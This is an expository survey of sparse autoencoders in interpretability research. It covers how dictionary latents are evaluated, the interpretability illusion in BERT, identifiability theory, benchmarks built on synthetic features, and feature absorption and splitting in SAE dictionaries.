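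On average, the SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank deeper into the network. By layer 4 the latents did about as well as the independent components, and in the final layer they hardly improved on the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, but also that the scoring may be at fault. Latents in later layers may respond to more complex patterns and may be best explained by their effect on the output, which the explainer never saw. The result supports SAEs as a way to find describable directions in the early layers of small models, but leaves it unclear how much better they are than the alternatives near the output.

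Bricken and colleagues also used human judgement. Evaluators read the texts that activated a latent and judged whether an interpretation fitted them, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that the typical latent was interpretable. For latents that corresponded to a definite set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, they could instead calculate how much more likely those tokens were when the latent was active. Kim and colleagues note that manual studies of SAEs usually cover about a hundred latents. With a sample of that size, an estimate of the share of latents that are interpretable can be off by about ten percentage points through sampling error alone.

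Neither group had shown that the method would work on a model that people use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

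Templeton and colleagues closely examined four latents, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each latent, Claude 3 Opus used a rubric to rate how well the description fitted about 1,000 activating texts. It rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the descriptions and weaker ones as less consistent. For example, the bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent to mechanical instructions about which holes to pass parts through. Templeton and colleagues consider several possible causes, including interference between overlapping directions, slightly wrong descriptions, and the network's use of weak activations to represent uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

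These results show that an SAE can find precise latents for fairly abstract concepts in a large model. They don't show how common such latents are, because Templeton and colleagues chose these four for their straightforward interpretations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, so they had no activating texts to describe. The ratings measure only precision, since Claude 3 Opus rated only texts that activated the latent. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure.

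### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with random directions is important because random directions can look meaningful. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in the final layer of BERT, an older language model, before anyone had trained SAEs on such models (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They collected about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. They computed a 768-dimensional activation for each sentence and looked at the ten sentences from one source whose activations lay furthest along a given direction.

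Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and cases. A description of the unit based on only one source would have been convincing but wrong for the other two.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in the following shares:

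| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a single unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The annotators found few patterns in random sentences, so they were mostly not imagining the patterns. But the patterns did not distinguish the network's own units from arbitrary directions.

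Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each source also occupies its own region of activation space, so a different group of neighbours lies furthest along the same direction in each source. This is compatible with Diaconis and Freedman's result that most projections look like a bell curve, because the inputs with the ten largest values can have something in common even if the rest of the distribution has no structure.

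Some directions in BERT did have a more stable meaning. In any one source, 23–30% of unit-token pairs showed a steady trend, with the token becoming more common or rarer as the unit's activation rose. About 1.6% of pairs trended in the same direction in all four sources, a small share but well above chance.

The illusion is a decisive objection to the top-examples test, but it has less force against SAE latents that pass the prediction test. A description of ten neighbouring sentences should not predict activations elsewhere, and random directions scored worse than latents in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. Testing a latent on a different kind of data provides stronger evidence. The four latents that Templeton and colleagues studied also fire on relevant images, although the SAEs were trained only on activations from text. A pattern that depended on the peculiarities of one text collection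 would be unlikely to carry over to images.

### Sensitivity to similar inputs

When a sensitivity test relies on a written description of a latent, a low score can mean either that the latent misses some instances of its concept or that the description is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and ask it to write ten new ones with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

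They applied the method to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, trained on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Most of the latents they tested scored well. But of the 1,347 whose descriptions had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. So a description could score very well even when the latent missed most inputs of the kind it seemed to detect.

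The language model may have written bad imitations of the examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 of the failed passages with the latents' real activating passages, without telling them which were which. The raters called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for a control group of passages that did activate the latents.

About 6% of the well-described latents had a sensitivity of 50% or less, which suggests that large gaps affect a minority. However, Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut to ten tokens on either side. The results may not hold for rare latents or ones that depend on long contexts. Average sensitivity was lower in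 larger dictionaries across seven kinds of SAE.

These figures are compatible with the sensitivity of below 0.1% in the base-rate example because the two calculations use different inputs. A latent may fire reliably on passages that closely resemble its examples, even if its written description covers far more. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this in early trials. When they added an automatically written description to the prompt, the new passages became less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

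Inspecting latents one at a time can also hide gaps in what they cover. Kim and colleagues' experts inspected one latent that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that fires only on "state". Their descriptions were accurate, but a side-by-side comparison showed that the broader latent seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". Someone who used it to find all such words would miss a common one, for reasons unrelated to meaning.

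### Failures that average scores hide

An average score for a dictionary gives every latent equal weight, although some latents account for much more of the activation than others. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had thousands of latents or more, the ten that fired most often contributed a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. Zhang and Wang therefore ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation, and scored each quarter of the ranking separately.

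Across more than 600 SAEs, the scorer ranked the three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was wider for BatchTopK SAEs (61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant), while JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang conclude that some SAEs look monosemantic on average while their most important latents remain polysemantic. The overall difference is only about two percentage points, and a low ranking score can also mean that a latent responds to one thing that is hard to describe. But a further test on artificial data supports their conclusion. Because they knew the true concepts in that data, they didn't need a language model as judge. The dominant latents were again less likely to respond to only one concept.

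Kim and colleagues looked for failures across all 16,384 latents of an SAE for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Three language models each described every latent, and three human experts sorted the latents into categories using classifiers trained on their decisions. They found the descriptions adequate for 45–51% of the latents. The largest group of failures, at 43–46%, consisted of latents whose activating passages had no coherent pattern, so better descriptions would not help.

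The percentages are rough because each expert judged only about 90 to 110 latents fully by hand, and the classifiers' labels for the rest agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the paper's authors prepared with help from a language model. The comparison with automated scoring is more informative. The human experts identified 67–87% of the latents in the reference set that had no coherent pattern. A rule based only on default score thresholds identified 10% of these latents and labeled 58% of them well explained. Thresholds on automated scores may therefore overstate how much of a dictionary is interpretable.

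### Effects on the output

A latent's effect on the output can also differ from what the inputs that activate it suggest. Liu and colleagues had an agent write two descriptions of each latent, one of what activates it and one of the tokens that increasing its activation makes more likely. Of 250 latents from five layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, 215 had two descriptions that both passed their tests. For 70.7% of those 215, the two descriptions expressed different concepts.

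Liu and colleagues judged that 63.7% of the latents responded to one concept and promoted a different but related one. For example, one latent responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. They found no established connection for another 7%, including a latent that responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The boundary between these groups is uncertain, because they made the judgements with the help of a language model and it is easy to find a loose connection between two lists of words.

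Predicting the next token involves turning evidence about the current text into a guess about what follows, as the apostrophe latent does when it promotes "s", so a difference between the two descriptions is not in itself a defect. The output test requires that someone who knows the description can predict the effect. The apostrophe latent passes easily, the tourism latent arguably passes, and the "progress" latent fails. A label based only on activating texts would leave out the effect in all three cases.

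Latents with different input descriptions can also have similar effects on a model's output. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessive forms such as "whose". In a sample, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. When Zhang and Wang added each latent's decoder direction to activations where neither latent was naturally active, the resulting changes in the output were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

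### Concepts without a ready description

All of these tests depend on someone finding words for a pattern, which favors concepts that people already have. The Othello experiment described earlier shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose a latent in that network fires when a certain square holds a disc belonging to the player to move. An explainer using the categories black and white might describe it as a detector for black discs. Since the players alternate, that description would be right about half the time, and the latent would look like noise. The description "mine" would get a nearly perfect score for the same latent.

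Language models used as explainers have similar limitations. Cunningham and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes struggled to find patterns that depended on the next or previous token. Kim and colleagues needed separate categories for descriptions that missed a shared piece of spelling and descriptions that missed a shared context. People miss patterns too. One of Kim and colleagues' experts read the suggested label "missing" before looking at a latent's activating texts, found few matches and rejected the label. The expert accepted it only after noticing that the texts expressed the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted".

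The bias has limits, because a description can combine familiar words into an unfamiliar concept. "Words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'" is short and easy to test, but nobody would have listed it in advance as a concept to look for. A supervised probe requires someone to name the concept first, whereas with an SAE a person only has to recognise the pattern after training has chosen the direction, which is easier.

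The bias therefore affects failed descriptions more than successful ones. If a description predicts a latent's activations on new and varied text, the latent tracks the described property, or something very close to it, however familiar that property is. If no description works, the latent may combine unrelated things, or it may respond to one thing that neither people nor language models have managed to describe. The scores cannot distinguish these two cases. They also do not establish that a describable property comes from what the network learned. That requires other controls, such as running the same tests on a network with random weights.

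## Whether sparse coding recovers the network's own features

When a short description predicts a latent's activations on new text, the simplest explanation is that the network represents the described property and the SAE has found its direction. On this account, the network adds up a few feature directions for each input, sparse coding recovers them from the sum, and the latents are interpretable because the features are interpretable. Mathematicians have proved parts of this account under stated conditions, and researchers can test it on artificial data whose features they chose.

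### The premises of the recovery explanation

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, make the case for this explanation at length. It rests on five premises:

1. The linear representation hypothesis is true, so each activation is a weighted sum of feature directions.
2. Only a few features are present on any one input.
3. The directions are distinct enough that different small sets of features produce different activations.
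4. The training data contain every feature often enough, and in enough different combinations.
5. Training can find the right dictionary, and the encoder can find the right coefficients for it.

Features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to order and scale. The first four premises concern identifiability, and the fifth concerns whether an SAE finds the identifiable features. The explanation also requires that people can describe the features, which Klindt and colleagues treat as an optional assumption. If people could not describe them, an SAE that recovered them perfectly would still fail every test in the previous section.

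Klindt and colleagues tested the first premise on an image model. They generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and compared the model's activation for the joint picture with the sum of its activations for the separate pictures. Over ten such examples, the sum resembled the joint activation significantly more than the two single activations resembled each other. The same comparison on raw pixels found no significant difference. This is only modest support for the premise, because they measured resemblance by the angle between vectors, which cannot distinguish a sum from an average, and because pairs of objects in a picture are an easy case.

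Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a theoretical argument for the same premise. They consider a network that learns to classify inputs that depend on a list of underlying variables z. The true probabilities of the labels are softmax(W\*z), so each label's score is a weighted sum of the variables. They assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that the last layer before the output has at least as many dimensions as the rank of W\*, which is the number of independent combinations of variables that affect the labels. Under these assumptions, they prove that the part of the activation that affects the output is Az for some matrix A. The network's final step is linear and has to produce scores that are linear in z, so the part of the activation it uses must also be linear in z, even if earlier layers transform the variables nonlinearly.

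When the layer has fewer dimensions than there are relevant combinations, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In a test with eight relevant combinations, networks with a nonlinear encoder reached a lower loss than linear ones whenever the layer had fewer than eight dimensions, and the difference vanished at eight. The theorem therefore allows superposition only when the labels depend on no more combinations of the variables than the layer has dimensions, even if there are more variables than dimensions. Nobody knows whether large language models meet this condition. The theorem also concerns the layer just before the output, while researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do not show whether a network would learn a linear representation when it could learn a nonlinear one, because their first step was linear by design.

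### Guarantees from signal processing

If we assume that activations are linear sums of features, recovering those features is a problem that statisticians and engineers have studied for decades. Independent component analysis solves the case without superposition, where there are no more features than dimensions. It assumes that the features are statistically independent. If at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine all of them up to order and scale.

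Independent component analysis can recover the sources because a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so the sources lie along the directions where the data look least Gaussian. In the two-unit layer from earlier, variance could not single out the directions of two independent and equally common properties, A and B. But the projection onto A's direction takes only two values, 0 and 5, while the projection onto the direction midway between A and B takes three, and independent component analysis can use this difference. Its guarantee no longer applies once features outnumber dimensions, which is the case SAEs are designed for.

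Compressed sensing allows more features than dimensions but assumes we already know the dictionary D. Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of up to 2k columns of D is linearly independent, then z = z′, so the code is unique. The condition fails, for example, for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) with k = 2. The activation (1, 1) could then come from the first two features at strength 1 each or from the third alone at about 1.4.

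A unique code can still be hard to find. In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that minimising the L1 norm finds it whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

where μ, the coherence, is the largest overlap between any two columns in absolute value. At μ = 0.1 this guarantees success for up to five active features, far fewer than the 30 to 100 active latents of current SAEs. But the bound covers the worst possible combination of features, and for random directions much more is possible. Shi and colleagues report that sparse optimisation can succeed when the number of dimensions is proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. A single linear map that works for every combination needs a number nearly quadratic in k. With 50 active features out of 28,000, and leaving out constant factors, k·ln(28,000/k) is about 316, while k² is 2,500. Sparse recovery in a layer of 4,096 dimensions is therefore plausible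 if somebody supplies the dictionary.

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well, which requires further assumptions about the data, since features that always appear together in the same proportion cannot be told apart. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, state a set of sufficient conditions for SAEs:

- No two latents always occur together, and each occurs in several different combinations.
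- Within each combination that occurs, the strengths vary freely over some range.
- For any coefficients z on the latents of two observed combinations, the dictionary roughly preserves length: (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for some small δ.

The classical form of the length condition, the restricted isometry property, applies to every possible combination of k latents, which makes it impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues need it only for combinations that occur in the data. They prove that if two SAEs meet the conditions and reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, and the difference goes to zero as ε does.

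The theorem compares two SAEs, but it also applies to the network's own features if they form a decomposition that meets the same conditions. That decomposition can replace one of the SAEs, and the other must then be close to it. However, the theorem guarantees little when the error ε is as large as it was for the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, which left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

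### Guarantees for the autoencoder

The classical guarantees also assume a search for the best code, while an SAE computes its code in one step. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE with no constant terms or L1 penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They prove that the best such SAE recovers the features exactly in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature. With exactly as many latents as features, no other solution is as good.

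Neither condition fits the usual picture of a language model. SAEs for these models use tens of latents per token. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, which limits it to at most twice as many features as dimensions, whereas the Qwen-Scope dictionaries have 16 to 64 times as many latents as dimensions.

Cui and colleagues show that the same SAE can shrink features' values or lose them entirely when an input contains several features. One of their examples uses three directions at 120 degrees to one another, like the vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ from earlier. If the three features are present at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the activation is (0.3, 0.17). The encoder's dot products with the three directions are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so after the ReLU only the first feature remains, at less than half its original strength.

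The three vectors in this example add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation as the original strengths, and no method could tell the two cases apart. This ambiguity arises because too many features are active for the number of dimensions. The one-step encoder adds a separate error. It returns 0.3, 0 and 0, while a sparse coding search would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reconstructs the activation perfectly. A real SAE has a separate encoder matrix and constants, which can reduce the encoder's error.

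*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that good reconstruction is not enough to identify features. The paper approximates the loss by how well the SAE reconstructs each feature on its own, which is accurate when inputs contain at most about one feature on average. This loss is zero whenever the SAE maps every feature direction to itself. Many dictionaries do this if there are more latents than features, and the paper gives an example with almost zero loss whose directions match none of the four true features. The half-axes in the 120-degree example were another such dictionary, but the L1 penalty ruled them out. The choice between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well therefore depends on how strongly the sparsity rule separates them.

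Training can also stop at a bad dictionary when a better one exists. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. One latent fires on both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), and the other never fires. The total squared error is 1, although the correct dictionary would bring it to zero. Yet the gradient is zero, because no small change to the active latent reduces the error and small changes to the dead latent have no effect. This is one reason it helps to reset dead latents during training, as Bricken and colleagues did.

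Nelson and colleagues examined how much the usual encoder contributes to such failures. This encoder is close to linear, and earlier work on neural sparse coding had found such encoders too simple even for a fixed dictionary. Nelson and colleagues generated activations in 768 dimensions from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time. They trained SAEs that allow negative coefficients, because the artificial features could be positive or negative. The mean squared error was 0.318 with the usual encoder and 0.001 with an encoder that revises its estimate over five steps.

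The one-step SAEs had better dictionaries than codes. When Nelson and colleagues ran a classical search algorithm on dictionaries from separate training runs, the sets of active latents overlapped by 91%, compared with 49% for the sets from the SAEs' own encoders. So an SAE can have nearly the right directions and still often activate the wrong latents, which causes errors in descriptions based on activating texts.

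On a real language model, Pythia-160M, a better encoder lowered the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but separate training runs agreed less than before. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to optimisation difficulties. Another possibility is that the model's activations are not exact sparse sums, so a more flexible encoder finds many equally good ways to approximate them.

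### Tests with artificial features

To test an SAE on artificial data, a researcher chooses the feature directions, generates activations from them, trains the SAE on the activations alone and compares its dictionary with the original directions. The activations are sparse linear sums by construction, so if the SAE doesn't recover the directions, that suggests a problem with one of the other premises. The experiment cannot show that a language model's activations are sparse sums, even if the SAE recovers every direction.

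In 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and the directions their SAE learned closely matched the true ones. The match held for dictionaries with one to about eight times as many latents as features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests were too easy because they used only about twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov et al. placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on each input, and tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, from nested subsets of its latents, which encourages the smallest subset to learn common, general properties. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per input, matching the data.

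When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because it fixes the number of active latents for every input, which leaves training less freedom to settle on a different solution.

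TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. The other SAEs missed them because of how they were trained or how they enforce sparsity. Their failure is also less surprising because this test may involve more interference than language models do. For active features of strength 1, the typical interference is √(20/100), or about 0.45. With 3,180 absent features, about 40 will give a reading above 1 by chance, twice the number of features present. Such errors would almost never happen in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, where the typical interference was 0.11.

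Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features unequal frequencies, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare latents seen in practice. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. If the recovered features are the most common ones, TopK found the directions behind nearly all occurrences, and the other SAEs found the directions behind about half. The SAEs would then be much better at describing typical activations than at finding a rare feature, such as one that represents an unusual kind of dangerous request.

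*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark with more realistic relations between features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active on an average input. Most features are rare, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a specific feature can appear only if a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. They regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model.

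None of the SAEs they tested recovered the features perfectly, and reconstruction was again a poor guide to recovery. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite reconstructing the activations relatively badly. Matching pursuit is an algorithm that repeatedly selects the latent that best matches the part of the activation still unexplained. SAEs based on it reconstructed well but did not learn the true features, because they used latents to fit the interference between overlapping directions. So although a one-step encoder is too weak to find the best code, a stronger one can reconstruct well even with a wrong or incomplete dictionary. A similar worry about powerful search was part of why Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder.

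Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested the original SAE design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, to map when it recovers the features and when it merges pairs in which one feature occurs only with the other. The tests used 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active on an average input. Full recovery required a separate latent within about 18 degrees of every feature.

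None of 200 training runs achieved this, and none merged a pair. Nor did any of 3,300 further runs with a more common training method, although 1,100 of those had too few latents to succeed. In the first 200 runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent met the threshold. The median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, compared with roughly 0.35 for random directions. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Training for twice as long at the most successful 256-latent setting raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729.

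The codes in these runs were not sparse. At one setting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on an average input, although only eight features were. With almost twice as many active latents as dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct nearly anything, so good reconstruction does little to constrain the directions. Researchers usually adjust the penalty until the number of active latents reaches a chosen target, and few would accept an SAE with this many active. But a stronger penalty did not solve the problem within the range Plascencia tested. The match with the true features improved up to λ = 0.003 and was worse at 0.01.

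The tests differ in how much the features interfere with one another. The last column gives this interference as √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions, as in the earlier calculations.

| Test | Dimensions | Features | Active at once | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 256 | 512 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 0.21 |
| Nelson and colleagues | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.23 |
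| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 8 | 0.35 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.45 |

TopK found almost every feature in the hardest of these settings when all were equally common, while the L1 penalty failed in an easier one. Sparse coding can therefore recover features in superposition even under heavy interference, as the theory suggests, but whether a given SAE does so also depends on its sparsity rule, its encoder and how often each feature occurs. For a language model with 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features would give an interference of 0.16, near the easy end of the table. That figure assumes that about as many features are active as latents, and the researcher chose the number of active latents. If the model has many more weak features active at once, the problem could be as hard as any in the table.

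### Judging recovery in a real model

Nobody can compare a real model's SAE dictionary with the true features, so researchers use indirect scores. The most common is reconstruction, but the artificial tests show that it can be high when recovery of the true features is close to zero. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the SynthSAEBench data to check three other kinds of score against the ground truth.

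Two of the scores measure what happens to a classifier when the researcher switches off the latents most associated with a property. One, spurious correlation removal, was negatively correlated with true recovery when many latents were switched off at once. On a real language model, both scores fell as training progressed with 500 latents switched off, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The most reliable score measured how well a classifier using only a few latents detects known properties across 113 datasets, but even it did not reliably rank SAEs with similar designs.

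Chanin could not check automated interpretability scores in this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. The recovery explanation depends on describable latents matching the network's own features, and that match therefore remains untested on data with known answers. High scores may not require recovery, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on a real model.

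## What the training objective favours, whatever the network does

Some properties of a dictionary follow from the loss function and would appear whatever network produced the activations. We need to know which ones before we treat a latent's behaviour as evidence about the network. The guarantees in the previous section assume a list of true features and give conditions under which an SAE finds them. Dorrell does not assume such a list, and derives conditions that a dictionary must meet if no small change to it would lower the loss. The analysis covers the standard loss, with an L1 penalty and non-negative latent activations, and assumes the best possible code for each input rather than the code a one-step encoder would produce.

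### The convex-hull condition

Dorrell's main condition relates the angle between two latents' directions to how each latent behaves while the other is off. Let uⱼ be latent j's activation divided by its average over all inputs, and let θᵢⱼ be the angle between the decoder directions of latents i and j. For two latents, the condition is

min uⱼ ≤ 1 − cos θᵢⱼ ≤ max uⱼ,

where the minimum and maximum run only over inputs on which latent i is off. The same must hold with i and j swapped.

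For a whole dictionary, the condition is stricter. Take the inputs on which latent i is off, and consider all the weighted averages of them, with weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. At least one of these averages must give uⱼ = 1 − cos θᵢⱼ for every latent j at the same time. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull, so in symbols

(1 − cos θᵢ₁, …, 1 − cos θᵢₘ) ∈ conv{(u₁, …, uₘ) on inputs where fᵢ = 0}.

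The upper limit for a pair comes from a small change that keeps the reconstruction exact. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and latent j's direction is tilted slightly by adding ε·dᵢ to it. Wherever latent j fires, it now supplies a little of dᵢ, so latent i's activation can fall by εfⱼ, an average reduction of ε times the average of fⱼ. But on inputs where latent i is already off, its activation would have to become negative. The SAE can avoid this only by moving its constant b back along dᵢ and raising latent i on every input, by ε times the largest value fⱼ takes while latent i is off. The tilt lowers the penalty if that largest value is smaller than the average of fⱼ. If the directions overlap, tilting also lengthens latent j's direction, which multiplies the average reduction by 1 − cos θᵢⱼ.

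Independent sparse properties pass this test easily. Suppose "square" is present at a fixed strength in 10% of inputs, whether or not "blue" is present. Then u for the "square" latent is 10 or 0, and both values occur while the "blue" latent is off. Since 1 − cos θ is between 0 and 2, the pair passes at any angle.

Mutually exclusive categories also do well. If category j occurs with frequency qⱼ and some inputs belong to no category, latent i meets the condition when the sum of qⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ) over the other categories is at most 1. Perpendicular directions always satisfy this, and every arrangement does once about half of all inputs belong to no category. If every input belongs to a category, the sum must be exactly 1. The three vectors at 120 degrees from earlier meet this requirement, because the other two categories each have frequency 1/3 and 1 − cos 120° is 1.5, which gives 2 × 1/3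 × 1.5 = 1.

A pair of latents can be strongly correlated and still pass if each sometimes fires strongly without the other. A pair fails if one latent fires only when the other does, unless their directions are identical. It can also fail if the two latents are never off together and their directions are close, because a single latent could then replace much of what both contribute.

### Splitting and absorption

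Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent should fire only when a "dog" latent does. While the "dog" latent is off, u for the "labrador" latent is always 0, and the condition requires 1 − cos θ = 0, which is impossible for two different directions. A dictionary that contains both latents in their natural form is therefore never optimal, even if the network stores "dog" and "labrador" along perpendicular directions.

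Suppose the network represents a labrador as (1, 1) and any other dog as (1, 0), where the first axis represents "dog" and the second represents whatever is special to labradors. Suppose also that a fifth of the dogs are labradors.

| Dictionary | L1 for a labrador | L1 for another dog | Average over dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.08 |

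Both dictionaries reconstruct every dog exactly. In the second, the "labrador" latent represents the whole labrador, including that it is a dog, so the first latent fires only on other dogs. Training can move from the first dictionary to the second in small steps. Tilting the "labrador" direction from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1) already lowers the sparsity penalty for a labrador from 2 to about 1.90.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) named this feature absorption. Dorrell gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not fire on "short", because a separate latent for "short" fires instead. The latent in Kim and colleagues' study that covered words beginning with "sta" except "state" shows the same pattern.

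In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent, such as one for dogs, with several narrower ones, such as one for each breed. For example, Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, which the loss favours. Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

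A researcher who finds no general "dog" latent in a large dictionary therefore cannot conclude that the network has no general representation of dogs, because the dictionary would lack the latent whether or not the network had that representation. Similarly, if a general latent has strange exceptions, the researcher cannot conclude that the network treats those dogs differently.

A hierarchy also affects a dictionary that is too small to give the narrower property its own latent. Dorrell derives a second condition, on what an optimal dictionary may leave in its reconstruction error. A property that varies widely while each latent is off can stay in the error. But if "labrador" never occurs without "dog", the "dog" latent must include part of the "labrador" direction, even if the network stores the two at right angles. In the example above, the best single direction for all dogs is about 13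 degrees from the network's "dog" direction.

### The check on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on an existing SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The test used about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the SAE's training dataset, and covered the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of those tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition, nor did any of the 77 million pairs tested when Dorrell included rarer latents. Dorrell also tested some sets of up to 100 latents jointly and found no violations.

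To show that the test can fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations it had not been trained on. Across other layers of the same model, there were 146 violating pairs on layer 4, 22 on layer 6, none on layers 7 and 9, and 3 on layer 10. All of these violations were strict hierarchies, in which one latent fired only when another did. Across other datasets, there were no violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

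These hierarchies were absent from the original data. In English text, one latent responds to foreign words such as "résumé", and some latents for ordinary grammatical words almost always fire without it. In French text, it fires so widely that those latents never fire without it. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces fires on indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in English fires only inside deeper indentation. Labels based on English text would be useless for these latents in French text or Python code.

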